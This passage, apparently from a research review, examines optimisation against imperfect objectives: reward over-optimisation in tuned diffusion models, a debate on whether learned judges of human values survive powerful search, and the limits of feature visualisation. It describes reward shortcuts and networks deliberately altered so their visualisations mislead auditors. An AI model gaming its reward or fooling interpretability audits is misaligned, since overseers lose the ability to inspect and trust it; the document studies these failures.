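Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 more than doubles the true quality, to 2, the highest value any image can have. Reducing it further to 0.1 makes the quality negative, which is worse than not optimising at all, since x = 0 has a quality of zero. The objective does not show this drop in quality, because it rises from 1 to 4 to 10 as β falls.

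Testing the objective on typical images would not reveal the problem either. With β = 1, the penalty is the negative log density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, up to a constant. Across images drawn from that Gaussian, the objective and the true quality have a correlation of 0.985, and only about one image in 32,000 lies beyond x = 4, where the two start to move in opposite directions. But a search restricted to typical images would miss the best image, which is at x = 4.

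Not every error in an objective produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an objective that equals the true quality plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks every image correctly, so choosing the best of more candidates does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis that found other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

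Errors among the highest-ranked candidates do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches this conclusion about language models by comparing objectives that reverse the ranking of only the best answers or only the worst. If true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an unlimited search ends at 0.9 when the objective reverses the order of the top tenth, but still ends at 1 when it reverses the bottom tenth. In the paper's analysis, an objective that ranked only the top tenth correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one.

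### Image models tuned to a learned reward

Developers of diffusion models face this trade-off when they tune a model to produce pictures that people like. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, then change the diffusion model's weights so that the reward model scores its pictures higher. Unlike guidance, which leaves the weights fixed, this tuning changes the prior itself.

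To limit the change, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p. They look for a new distribution q that maximises

average of r(x) under q − β KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward. The solution is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β), the same form that Zhou and colleagues derived for activations. If p is the Gaussian from the illustration and r(x) = x, then q is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of 1/β. Its average true quality is 0.75, 1.875 and −2.625 for the three values of β. Sampling from a distribution instead of looking for a single best image therefore gives nearly the same rise and fall.

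Trained models show a similar pattern. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), tuning a diffusion model to a learned reward usually raises that reward, but true quality improves only briefly, and further tuning can make the pictures worse. A heavy KL penalty reduces the damage but also slows the improvement, as a large β does in the illustration. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) likewise finds that methods that only maximise the reward are highly prone to over-optimisation, often with a loss of quality and diversity. The paper proposes a remedy, but says that using the reward's gradient directly without over-optimising is an open problem.

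The faults are often visible. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of optimising two widely used reward models, PickScore and HPS. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) adds exaggerated object features and unnatural layouts. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repeated structures and over-amplified local patterns, much like the duplicated fragments in early activation maximisation. It attributes these to applying an identical reward at consecutive denoising steps, which encourages shortcuts that accumulate reward without improving the picture. Unlike static, the pictures still have recognisable subjects, and a little extra sharpness or colour may have been an improvement before the tuning took it too far.

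Keeping the diffusion model's weights fixed does not prevent such shortcuts. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts only the starting noise, to make a set of pictures more varied. When the objective was perceptual distance, the search sometimes blurred one picture, which increased its distance from the others without adding real variety. When the objective was the difference between colour histograms, the search tended to produce plain backgrounds in different colours. Blurred pictures and plain backgrounds can both be quite natural, so a prior is unlikely to exclude them.

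Developers have tried several remedies. *GRPO-Guard* mentions larger reward models and combinations of several, which need more computation. *NormGuard* cites methods that compare pictures in pairs instead of rating each one, and others that replace the preference model with a detector of generated images. All of these change which images are scored wrongly, and a long enough search may find the new errors.

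Average quality can also hide a growing error. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots that learn from a visual reward, found that the task success rate could rise while one specific failure became more common. The usual test for over-optimisation, which checks for a fall in some independent measure of quality, would not have detected this.

### The most face-like face

The same difference between producing typical images and searching for the best one is also central to a dispute about AI risk. Katja Grace started the dispute in 2022 with AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which questions the argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Part of that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. For example, a system with all of them except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever.

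Grace answers that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose does not look like a typical face. Yet networks trained on photographs generate faces with noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits had obviously abnormal features, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's examples are little evidence of what slight errors would do.

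Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that the test would be whether the supposedly most face-like image looked human. People then disagreed about which image that would be. One candidate is the face at the point of highest density in a generator's latent space. For StyleGAN2, that point is the zero code, which produces an ordinary face. Another candidate is the image that most strongly activates a face classifier, and that image would probably look as strange as others optimised without constraints.

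Those who side with Grace argue that the second image is irrelevant because nobody makes faces that way. A diffusion model learns the distribution of faces in great detail and produces good ones by sampling from it, with a classifier or a prompt only narrowing the choice. A planning system could work the same way, with a generative model proposing realistic courses of action and a learned judge favouring the better ones. To get a good essay, on this view, one should sample from the distribution of good essays instead of searching for the text that a judge scores highest. Developers can improve the generator and the judge together, and better generators have already produced better pictures with the same judge. If the search stays near the learned distribution, the judge may never need to withstand extreme optimisation.

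Critics accept that generators make good faces, but say that choosing between possible futures takes a different ability. Producing typical faces requires a model of what is common, while choosing a future requires a judge of what is good. That judge has to stay accurate on the options a powerful search selects, which is much harder than being accurate on typical examples. Replacing the learned judge with careful people would not solve the problem, because a plan could produce a convincing façade that they approve of.

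The opponents also object that staying near the learned distribution lowers quality whenever the best answer is unusual. The loss is small for faces, since a good picture of a face is also a typical one. But they predict that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, even with a classifier guiding it. Many of the best plans may also be unlike anything in the training data. The other side replies that a system can retrain on its own results, so that what was once unusual becomes typical, and that people manage to plan for strange futures.

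The 2016 experiments give mixed evidence on that prediction. The searches produced some subjects outside the generator's training categories, such as hotel rooms, but failed on giraffes. The earlier illustration also partly supports both sides, because a strong prior prevents the disaster at x = 10 but keeps the search from reaching the best image at x = 4.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* narrows the disagreement to whether developers can make a learned judge robust. It agrees with Grace that learned models are unlikely to leave out one vital thing, noting that diffusion models include nostrils when they generate faces. But a judge that is right about almost all natural inputs is not safe as the target of an enormous search. The essay recalls that in 2018 Yudkowsky expected trained networks to keep failing on special inputs that were absent from the training data but would look typical of it.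 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed. He thought that training on adversarial examples would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

According to the essay, later experiments give Christiano some support. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small changes to pictures, then looked for somewhat larger changes that would alter the classifiers' decisions. These changes had a length of at most 30, whereas two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. They also altered what people saw in the pictures, while random changes of the same length had no effect. The classifiers had apparently learned to rely on many of the same features as people do.

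This kind of training assumes that every image close to a labelled one should have the same label, so it teaches the classifier little about images further away. The digit classifier that failed on 85.2% of Song and colleagues' targeted examples had been trained this way. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai raises a related difficulty for judges of human values. No simple measure of distance shows which situations are equally good, and asking people about each new situation would be slow. People might also have adversarial examples, as Gaziv's experiment suggests.

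## Does the picture show the network's preference or the prior's?

An optimised picture can contain things the neuron ignores, even when the neuron responds to the picture for the right reason. The prior adds these things because they usually appear in such scenes.

### How a prior adds what a neuron ignores

Suppose that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance S, a matrix that records how much each feature of an image varies and which features vary together. The neuron is linear, a(x) = w·x, so it reads each feature with a fixed weight. The search maximises

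w·x − (β/2)(x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ),

where β is the weight of the prior. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so w = βS⁻¹(x − μ). Multiplying both sides by S/β gives

x̂ = μ + Sw/β.

If the features were independent with variance 1, S would be the identity matrix. The picture would then be μ + w/β and differ from the average image only in the features that affect the neuron's response. When features are correlated, S mixes in other features as well.

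Take two features, the amount of lawn mower in a picture and the amount of grass, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. A neuron that reads only the mower has w = (1, 0), so

Sw = (1, 0.8).

The picture shows the grass at 80% of the mower's strength, although removing the grass would leave the activation unchanged. The grass appears because it makes the image more probable under the prior. For the same amount of mower, the penalty is 2.78 times as large without the grass as with it.

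The grass in such a picture is therefore weak evidence about what the neuron responds to. If the neuron also responded to grass, with half the weight it gives to the mower, the grass would appear at 93% of the mower's strength instead of 80%, and few people would notice the difference. The grass would stay at its average level only if the neuron had the weights (1, −0.8), which means that grass would have to inhibit it. Changing β changes how far the whole picture departs from the average, but not these proportions.

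Replacing the penalty with another kind of learned prior does not help. Sampling in proportion to p(x) exp(a(x)/β) gives images whose average is again μ + Sw/β. Searching through a linear generator G(z) = μ + Lz has the same problem. If its codes come from a standard Gaussian, its images have covariance LLᵀ = S. A gradient step changes the code by ηLᵀw and the image by ηLLᵀw = ηSw, so even the first step adds grass.

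In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is better than dataset examples at separating the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. With an accurate prior, much of this advantage disappears. Among photographs whose mower feature is one unit above average, the grass feature is on average 0.8 units above average, and the optimised picture raises the two features in the same proportion. Olah and colleagues rank methods by the strength of the prior, from unconstrained search to dataset examples, and warn that a strong prior may introduce misleading correlations.

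When Nguyen and colleagues introduced DGN-AM, they argued that if an image synthesised for a lawn-mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. They may be right about this neuron, since grass is a useful clue for a classifier. But the argument only works if mowers and grass are unrelated in the prior, and their generator learned from ImageNet, where most mowers are probably on grass. The generator can break such associations when the objective pushes against them, as the brambling with a gazelle's horns showed. If the neuron did not respond to grass, though, the objective would neither favour nor oppose it, so grass in the image could still come from the prior.

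### What the 2016 controls rule out

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures came from the generator. They trained three networks of CaffeNet's design, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered ImageNet pictures. To make the altered pictures, they cut each one into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. They used the same generator throughout. Neurons for the altered classes gave cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail, while neurons for the ordinary classes in the same networks often gave whole, sharp objects in realistic colours.

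This rules out a generator that makes every picture whole, sharp and realistically coloured regardless of the neuron. But a network with these 2,000 classes has to distinguish an ordinary mower from a cut-up one, so it is trained to respond to wholeness in a way that an ordinary classifier is not. If a neuron doesn't distinguish whole objects from scattered parts, the generator can still determine which of them appears. Nguyen and colleagues write at one point that the global structure does not come from the prior, and at another that it does not come exclusively from the prior. The experiment supports only the second statement. It also doesn't show whether the grass comes from the network or the prior, because a blurred mower still stands on blurred grass.

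Another experiment examined why some classes never produced a complete object. The pictures for dogs, for example, were often patches of fur. The researchers took five such classes, moved the photographs of standard views (such as a terrier standing on its feet) into new classes, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Neurons for the standard views now produced a standing terrier and an entire school bus with wheels and windows. Neurons for the remaining photographs produced much the same fragments as before. The generator could therefore draw whole terriers and buses, so its limits did not cause the earlier fragments.

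Standard views had made up only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the terriers, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings, which had produced whole objects from the start. The proportion can't fully explain the results, since cups had come out badly at 18% and joysticks had come out well at 19%. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the bus had to be present for the neuron to respond. If a class has about 1,300 photographs, 2% is only 26, and the researchers had to make altered copies to fill the new class. A neuron trained on so few photographs might respond to one detail that they share, and the generator might fill in the rest of the bus.

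Better evidence about backgrounds comes from visualising CaffeNet at different stages of training, which Nguyen and colleagues did every 10,000 steps. Early pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to the garment itself. Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator each time, so the change must have come from the network. In the Gaussian example, if S and β stay the same, the picture can change only if w does.

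A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet classified only 20.2% of new photographs correctly. Its pictures were worse than those of a network with 57.4% accuracy but still recognisable, so the generator may have made up for some of what the weaker network had failed to learn.

The poorer pictures for GoogLeNet and ResNet also show that the generator alone does not guarantee a good result. But they make it hard to compare networks. If a picture of a bird is vaguer for ResNet than for CaffeNet, ResNet may have learned less about the shape of birds, or the generator may suit it less well. Nguyen and colleagues call finding a prior that works equally well for different architectures an open challenge.

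The generator could also leave out something that a neuron detects. For hidden neurons in CaffeNet, the researchers compared DGN-AM with their earlier method, which used total variation and started from averages of real images. The two methods often agreed on what a neuron detected. DGN-AM generally gave more realistic colours and textures, but it drew the faces of people and animals badly. Someone who saw only its pictures might therefore not have recognised a face detector.

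### Methods without a generative model

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that a learned generator makes it impossible to separate the contribution of the target network from that of the prior. "Impossible" is too strong, since the 2016 controls did separate them to some extent, but no single picture can do so. Their alternative is MACO, which writes the picture as

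x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. Their strengths, r, are fixed at the average over ImageNet photographs, and the search adjusts their phases, φ. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because the ordinary Fourier parameterisation had produced pictures with far too much fine detail when used on a vision transformer, a problem they did not see in older networks such as VGG. During the 256-step search, the program also crops the picture at random, to about a quarter of its area on average, and adds noise.

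The researchers made 500 class pictures for each of three networks. Each cell of the table gives MACO's result first and the ordinary Fourier method's second. The last row gives the range of accuracies when six other classifiers labelled the pictures.

| Measure | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class (lower is better) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
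| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 230.7 / 250.3 | 241.7 / 257.8 | 312.7 / 318.2 |
| Accuracy of other classifiers | 64–96% / 25–61% | 48–84% / 25–62% | 82–97% / 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, but the first two give higher scores to pictures that resemble photographs. Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of the comparison because a learned prior would inevitably improve such scores. These scores therefore can't show which method adds least of its own to the picture. Agreement among classifiers has the same weakness, since a prior that drew a convincing mower for every mower neuron would also score well.

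In other tests on FlexiViT, the full method gave an average class output of 5.1 and a Fréchet inception distance of 211. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that fades unimportant areas raised the class output to 11.7 but worsened the distance to 324.5. Most of that deterioration came from removing the crops. The crops and noise are therefore part of the prior, and they make the pictures more natural but lower the activation.

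The fixed wave strengths can also hide what a neuron detects. Suppose that a linear neuron reads wave k with strength |wₖ| and phase θₖ. Its activation is proportional to

Σ rₖ |wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ),

which is highest when φₖ = θₖ for every wave, however large or small each |wₖ| is. One neuron might respond mainly to broad shapes and another mainly to fine texture, but if their phases matched, MACO would produce the same picture for both. The strengths of the waves in the picture come entirely from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from the natural spectrum. On the other hand, an average spectrum contains no information about which objects occur together, so it can't put grass under a lawn mower.

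In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) share the objection to generative models but use photographs more directly. Their method makes the picture's activations inside the network resemble those for a set of reference images, rather than maximising an activation. For a class, the references are random training photographs. For a hidden neuron, they are patches of photographs that strongly activate it. The method sorts the activations in each channel by size, for both the picture and the references, and reduces the squared difference between values of the same rank. Repeated fragments would create too many high activations, so the method discourages them unless the references contain them too. It also applies smaller penalties to total variation and the norm.

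If most references show a mower on grass, matching them will add grass to the picture. Görgün and colleagues note that pictures for a neuron that detects a bird's beak might include grass for the same reason. For hidden neurons, they therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron under study. In their example of a neuron that detects ears, a background channel was strongly active but not relevant, and the weighting helped to keep the background out of the picture. The picture therefore depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are. The basic version for classes does not use relevance and compares only layers before the class neuron, so the neuron's own weights have no effect on the picture, which mainly shows how earlier layers represent photographs of the class.

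The prior in Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, contains much less information about photographs. Their method builds a picture from grids of different sizes,

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is a grid of r by r colour values, from a single value up to 224 by 224. The search adjusts all the grids together for 100 steps, to bring CLIP's code for the picture closer to its code for a sentence, and also applies random shifts and noise.

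Comparing the finest and coarsest grids shows why the method favours broad structure. If we ignore the tanh and the gradient is 1 at each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, one step of size η changes every value in the finest grid by η. The single value in the coarsest grid receives the sum of all the gradients, so it changes by 50,176η and shifts every pixel by that amount. For a checkerboard gradient of +1 and −1, the sum is zero and only the finest grid changes. The finest grid alone can still form any picture, so the method, like the Fourier parameterisation, affects which picture the search reaches without ruling any out.

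The results included recognisable volcanic eruptions and views of Cambridge on a winter night, with roughly the same distribution of spatial frequencies as photographs. Optimising pixels directly produced adversarial patterns. Adding shifts, noise and several CLIP models produced some structure, but only the full method gave a coherent scene. This suggests that a network trained to match images with text contains much of the information needed to arrange a scene, so global structure in an optimised picture need not come from a generator. However, the evidence consists mostly of example pictures, and the searches targeted CLIP's embedding of the whole image rather than single neurons.

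Fort and Whitaker also steered the pictures with extra text. They rewarded phrases such as "volumetric lighting" and penalised "Optical Character Recognition", because the pictures would otherwise spell out the subject in words. The penalty is sensible for making attractive pictures, but it removes evidence useful for studying CLIP, namely that written words can satisfy the objective. They also averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, which favours features that all three share over those particular to one. A method that uses no generative model can therefore still hide something important about the network.

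### Do networks respond to generated images as they do to photographs?

An optimised picture is a poor guide to how a network handles photographs if the network responds differently to generated images in general. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compared a network's responses to photographs and generated images without optimising any image for a neuron. They recorded a late layer of 64 neurons in Inception V3, trained to recognise scenes, for 793 photographs. For each photograph, they generated one image from a list of the objects in it and another from both the list and the photograph.

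The average activation was lower for the first kind of generated image in 42 of the 64 neurons, and for the second kind in 53. These counts can exaggerate the effect because they include very small drops, one of only 0.003. If the average were equally likely to rise or fall, about 32 neurons would show a drop. When the researchers repeated the test with ResNet50V2 and another collection of photographs, the average was lower in 38 and 37 neurons for Stable Diffusion's images, and in 34 and 31 for those of FLUX.1 [dev], which is close to half.

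A more specific comparison used neurons whose labels matched an object in the photograph, such as "desk" or "bridge". The photograph produced the stronger activation in 65.7% of comparisons with images generated from the list alone, and in 74.0% of comparisons with images that also started from the photograph. It also did so in more than half of the comparisons in every repeat experiment, but the figures ranged widely, from 53.6% to 71.8%. Some generated images may have left out or shrunk a listed object, which would lower the activation even if the network responded to both kinds of image in the same way.

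Sen Sarma and colleagues tested whether poor image quality could explain the difference. Moderate JPEG compression of the photographs lowered the average in only 12 neurons. Mild blur lowered it in 22, and medium blur in 37. With medium blur, the original photograph also won 57.1% of the comparisons for matching neurons. Loss of detail may therefore account for part of the effect.

Another result is hard to interpret, though it looks dramatic. The researchers selected neurons that a photograph had activated to at least 80% of their maximum. Each photograph had 0.80 such neurons on average, and only 0.06 and 0.16 stayed above that level for the two kinds of generated image. But neurons selected for their response to one photograph will usually respond less to almost anything else. Even compressing the same photograph reduced the number to 0.48. A second photograph with the same objects would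 have been a useful comparison.

If generated images lack some detail that a neuron responds to, a search might exaggerate whatever else excites the neuron, producing a picture that shows a real feature at an unrealistic strength. The study does not rule this out, because none of its images were optimised.

### Tests that separate the network from the prior

In the Gaussian example, S and w affect the picture only through their product. Finding out which is responsible for the grass requires changing one while keeping the other fixed, or testing the neuron on images that the search did not produce.

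One option is to keep the neuron and change the prior. Wang and Ponce did this with neurons in the brain, where a curved edge that appeared with both generators was a better clue to the neuron's preference than a bird that appeared with only one. But two generators trained on ordinary photographs will probably both associate mowers with grass, so grass appearing with both would not show that the neuron prefers it. It would be better to use a generator trained on pictures where mowers appear on tarmac as often as on grass. Without the correlation between mowers and grass, a neuron that responds only to mowers gives a picture with no extra grass, while one that gives grass half the weight of mowers gives a picture with grass at 50% of the mower's strength. With the ordinary prior, the figures for these two neurons were 80% and 93%, which are much harder to tell apart.

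Another option is to draw ordinary samples from the generative model, without the target network, and measure how much grass appears around a mower. DEXTER's class-name baseline similarly showed what Stable Diffusion could do without a search. Only grass beyond the amount in these samples would suggest that the neuron responds to grass. The comparison has to use mowers of similar size and prominence, because a search that enlarges the mower will also bring in more grass.

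Editing the image is more direct. The table shows the activations of three imaginary neurons, where 1 means a mower or grass is present and 0 means it is absent.

| Image | Reads only mowers | Gives grass half the weight | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mower on tarmac | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass without a mower | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty tarmac | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prior associates mowers with grass, an optimised picture would probably show a mower on grass for all three neurons, whereas the edited images distinguish them. Augustin and colleagues used the same principle when they changed the sand around a fiddler crab and left the crab almost unchanged. An edit can introduce errors, since a smeared patch where the grass used to be may affect the neuron. Trying several replacement backgrounds and making similar edits to areas that should not matter helps detect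 such errors.

One way to study a neuron without a generator is to slide a small patch across a real photograph and record where the activation drops. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with human labels based on this method, for neurons in a network that classifies scenes. One neuron was known to respond to television screens, and DGN-AM's pictures also showed people on the screens. The researchers took this as additional information about the neuron. But televisions often show people, so the generator might have added them. Covering the people in photographs of televisions, while leaving the rest of the screen visible, would help show whether the neuron responds to them.

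In the same paper, the researchers did use real data to resolve such a doubt. They optimised videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. The cause could have been that the network ignored the order of the frames, or that the generator draws still images. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's decision hardly changed, which supported the first explanation.

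Photographs are most useful when they separate features that usually occur together. In *Feature Visualization*, one picture optimised for a neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several pictures at once, with a reward for differing from each other. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better explanation. The reward can introduce unrelated details, so they also looked at photographs from the dataset. One that activated the neuron showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

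## Do the pictures help people predict what a network does?

If a picture shows what a unit detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. To test this, researchers show people a set of explanatory pictures for one unit, then show them two new images and ask which one activates the unit more. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

### Choosing between two photographs

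Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on channels in the middle layers of Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants chose between two photographs, one from each end of a channel's activation range. In some trials, they first saw nine pictures that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least, either all made with Olah and colleagues' optimisation method or all taken from the dataset. In the other trials, they saw no explanatory pictures.

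Ten people familiar with such networks chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with dataset examples. Without any pictures, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with dataset examples, and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without such experience, accuracy was 72% and 91% respectively, and the experts did no better than the others. With a single strongly activating picture instead of eighteen, accuracy was about 65% and 73%. Using channels picked for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

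One objection is that dataset examples have an unfair advantage because they are photographs, like the images in the test. Borowski and colleagues answer that these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. But someone with a wrong explanation can also do well on the test. Suppose a neuron responds only to lawn mowers, and the amounts of mower and grass in photographs have a correlation of 0.5. One test photograph is three standard deviations above the average amount of mower, and the other is three below. Someone who thinks the neuron detects grass will pick the photograph with more grass and still be right 99% of the time.

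Classifiers can succeed in the same way. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise 148 kinds of object from a network's activations. For each object, they then trained a second classifier to pick out photographs like the first one's false positives (for horses, photographs without a horse that it had mistaken for one). The second classifiers were trained without any pictures of their objects, but recognised them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first classifiers.

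### Choosing which part matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a test that makes such correlations less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Knowing that mowers and grass usually appear together doesn't help if one square covers the mower and the other covers the grass.

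Optimised pictures should have an advantage here if, as Olah and colleagues argued, they separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany those causes. The researchers tested 50 online participants in each condition. Accuracy was 60% without explanatory pictures and 67% with optimised ones. It was between 66% and 67% with the alternatives: dataset examples, a mixture of both kinds, and dataset examples blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the online participants.

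If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of 60% means they know it in 20% of trials, and 67% means they know it in 34%. The pictures therefore helped only a little. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63%. The square was crude because it could cover several features at once, and in some trials its position made little difference to the activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the position mattered more.

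### Other networks and other priors

Dataset examples also did better in a much larger study. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with more than 1,900 online participants and nine networks. With dataset examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine. Optimised pictures were less helpful for every network the researchers tried them on, but they were not tried on the vision transformers. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

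Optimised pictures from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, though dataset examples helped even more. This fits the explanation that adversarial patterns spoil many optimised pictures.

All three studies used Olah and colleagues' method, which relies on hand-made rules instead of a generative model. Borowski and colleagues left open whether other methods would do better. The user studies of DEXTER and EnergyDPS do not settle this, because their participants were not asked to predict activations.

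A learned prior would probably help people choose between photographs more accurately, because it makes optimised pictures more like dataset examples. But for a neuron that responds to mowers, it could do so merely by adding grass to the pictures. The test with covered squares would better measure whether the prior helps people identify what the neuron responds to.

### Networks altered to mislead

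Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Let F be the activation of a unit that detects feathers, and D the activation of one that detects doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced at any stage of an optimisation. They then added a unit that in effect computes

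A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term disappears and A = F. During optimisation E is 0, the second term disappears and A = D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the circuit made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

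Their second method needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce. When optimisation pushes activation past those levels, the added units steer it towards an image the researchers chose. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical visualisations, with no change in the network's accuracy.

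Both tricks depend on optimised pictures differing from photographs, so a better prior could make the tricks harder to carry out. A search that stopped at activations within the natural range would not trigger the silent units, and E would find it harder to recognise realistic pictures as optimised. But someone who knew which generator an auditor planned to use could train E on that generator's images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable way for outsiders, such as regulators, to audit a network they did not train.

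### Do optimised pictures take the same path through the network?

Geirhos and colleagues also studied an unaltered Inception V1. They optimised a picture for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were only about as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

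Geirhos and colleagues infer that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This may be too strong, because an optimised picture often has unusual colours and no background, so many units would respond to it differently even if it showed exactly what the class output relies on. The researchers accept such differences in early layers, but expected more agreement in middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

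A learned prior would probably help here, because a picture that looks more like a photograph should affect the early layers more as a photograph does. VITAL should do well almost by design, because it matches a picture's activations to those of reference photographs. But a randomly chosen photograph of a cat would also do well, without showing which parts of the cat matter. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient.

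### What a maximum cannot determine

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues asked what one could predict from perfect visualisations. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations, and has to predict the unit's activation for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the unit's range. They proved that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error if the unit could be any neural network. For every unit and rule, there is another unit with the same two images for which the rule's worst error is at least half the range.

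A smaller example shows why the two extremes reveal so little. Let an image have two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and compare these units:

a(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and b(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Both units reach their maximum activation of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black, so their visualisations are identical. When only the first pixel is white, one unit's activation is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1. Anyone predicting from the visualisations would give the same answer for both units, and that answer would be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

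The table shows what the two extreme images guarantee under different assumptions about the unit.

| What is known about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex or made of linear pieces | No | No |
| Its activation changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
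| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

These worst-case results show that a misleading unit could exist, but not how often trained networks contain one, so they are compatible with people choosing correctly 82% of the time.

A prior can solve the problem in the two-pixel example, where the two units' pictures are identical only because both pixels reach their upper limit. With a Gaussian prior that treats the pixels as independent and equally variable, the search would move the first pixel nine times as far from its average as the second for unit a, and the second nine times as far as the first for unit b. More generally, anyone who knows the prior's mean μ, covariance S and weight β can recover a linear unit's weights w from its picture x̂, since x̂ = μ + Sw/β.

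This does not extend to neural networks in general. Two units can respond most strongly to the same natural image but respond differently to most others, no matter how accurately the prior describes natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm what it does, and combining them with other methods such as dataset examples.

### Weaker activations, other triggers and suppression

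Even an accurate picture of what activates a unit most may be a poor guide to its more ordinary responses. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues gave people a harder test on two networks, replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised pictures and also fell sharply with dataset examples. The explanatory pictures had not changed, and the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top to suggest that the strongest responses were a different kind of behaviour.

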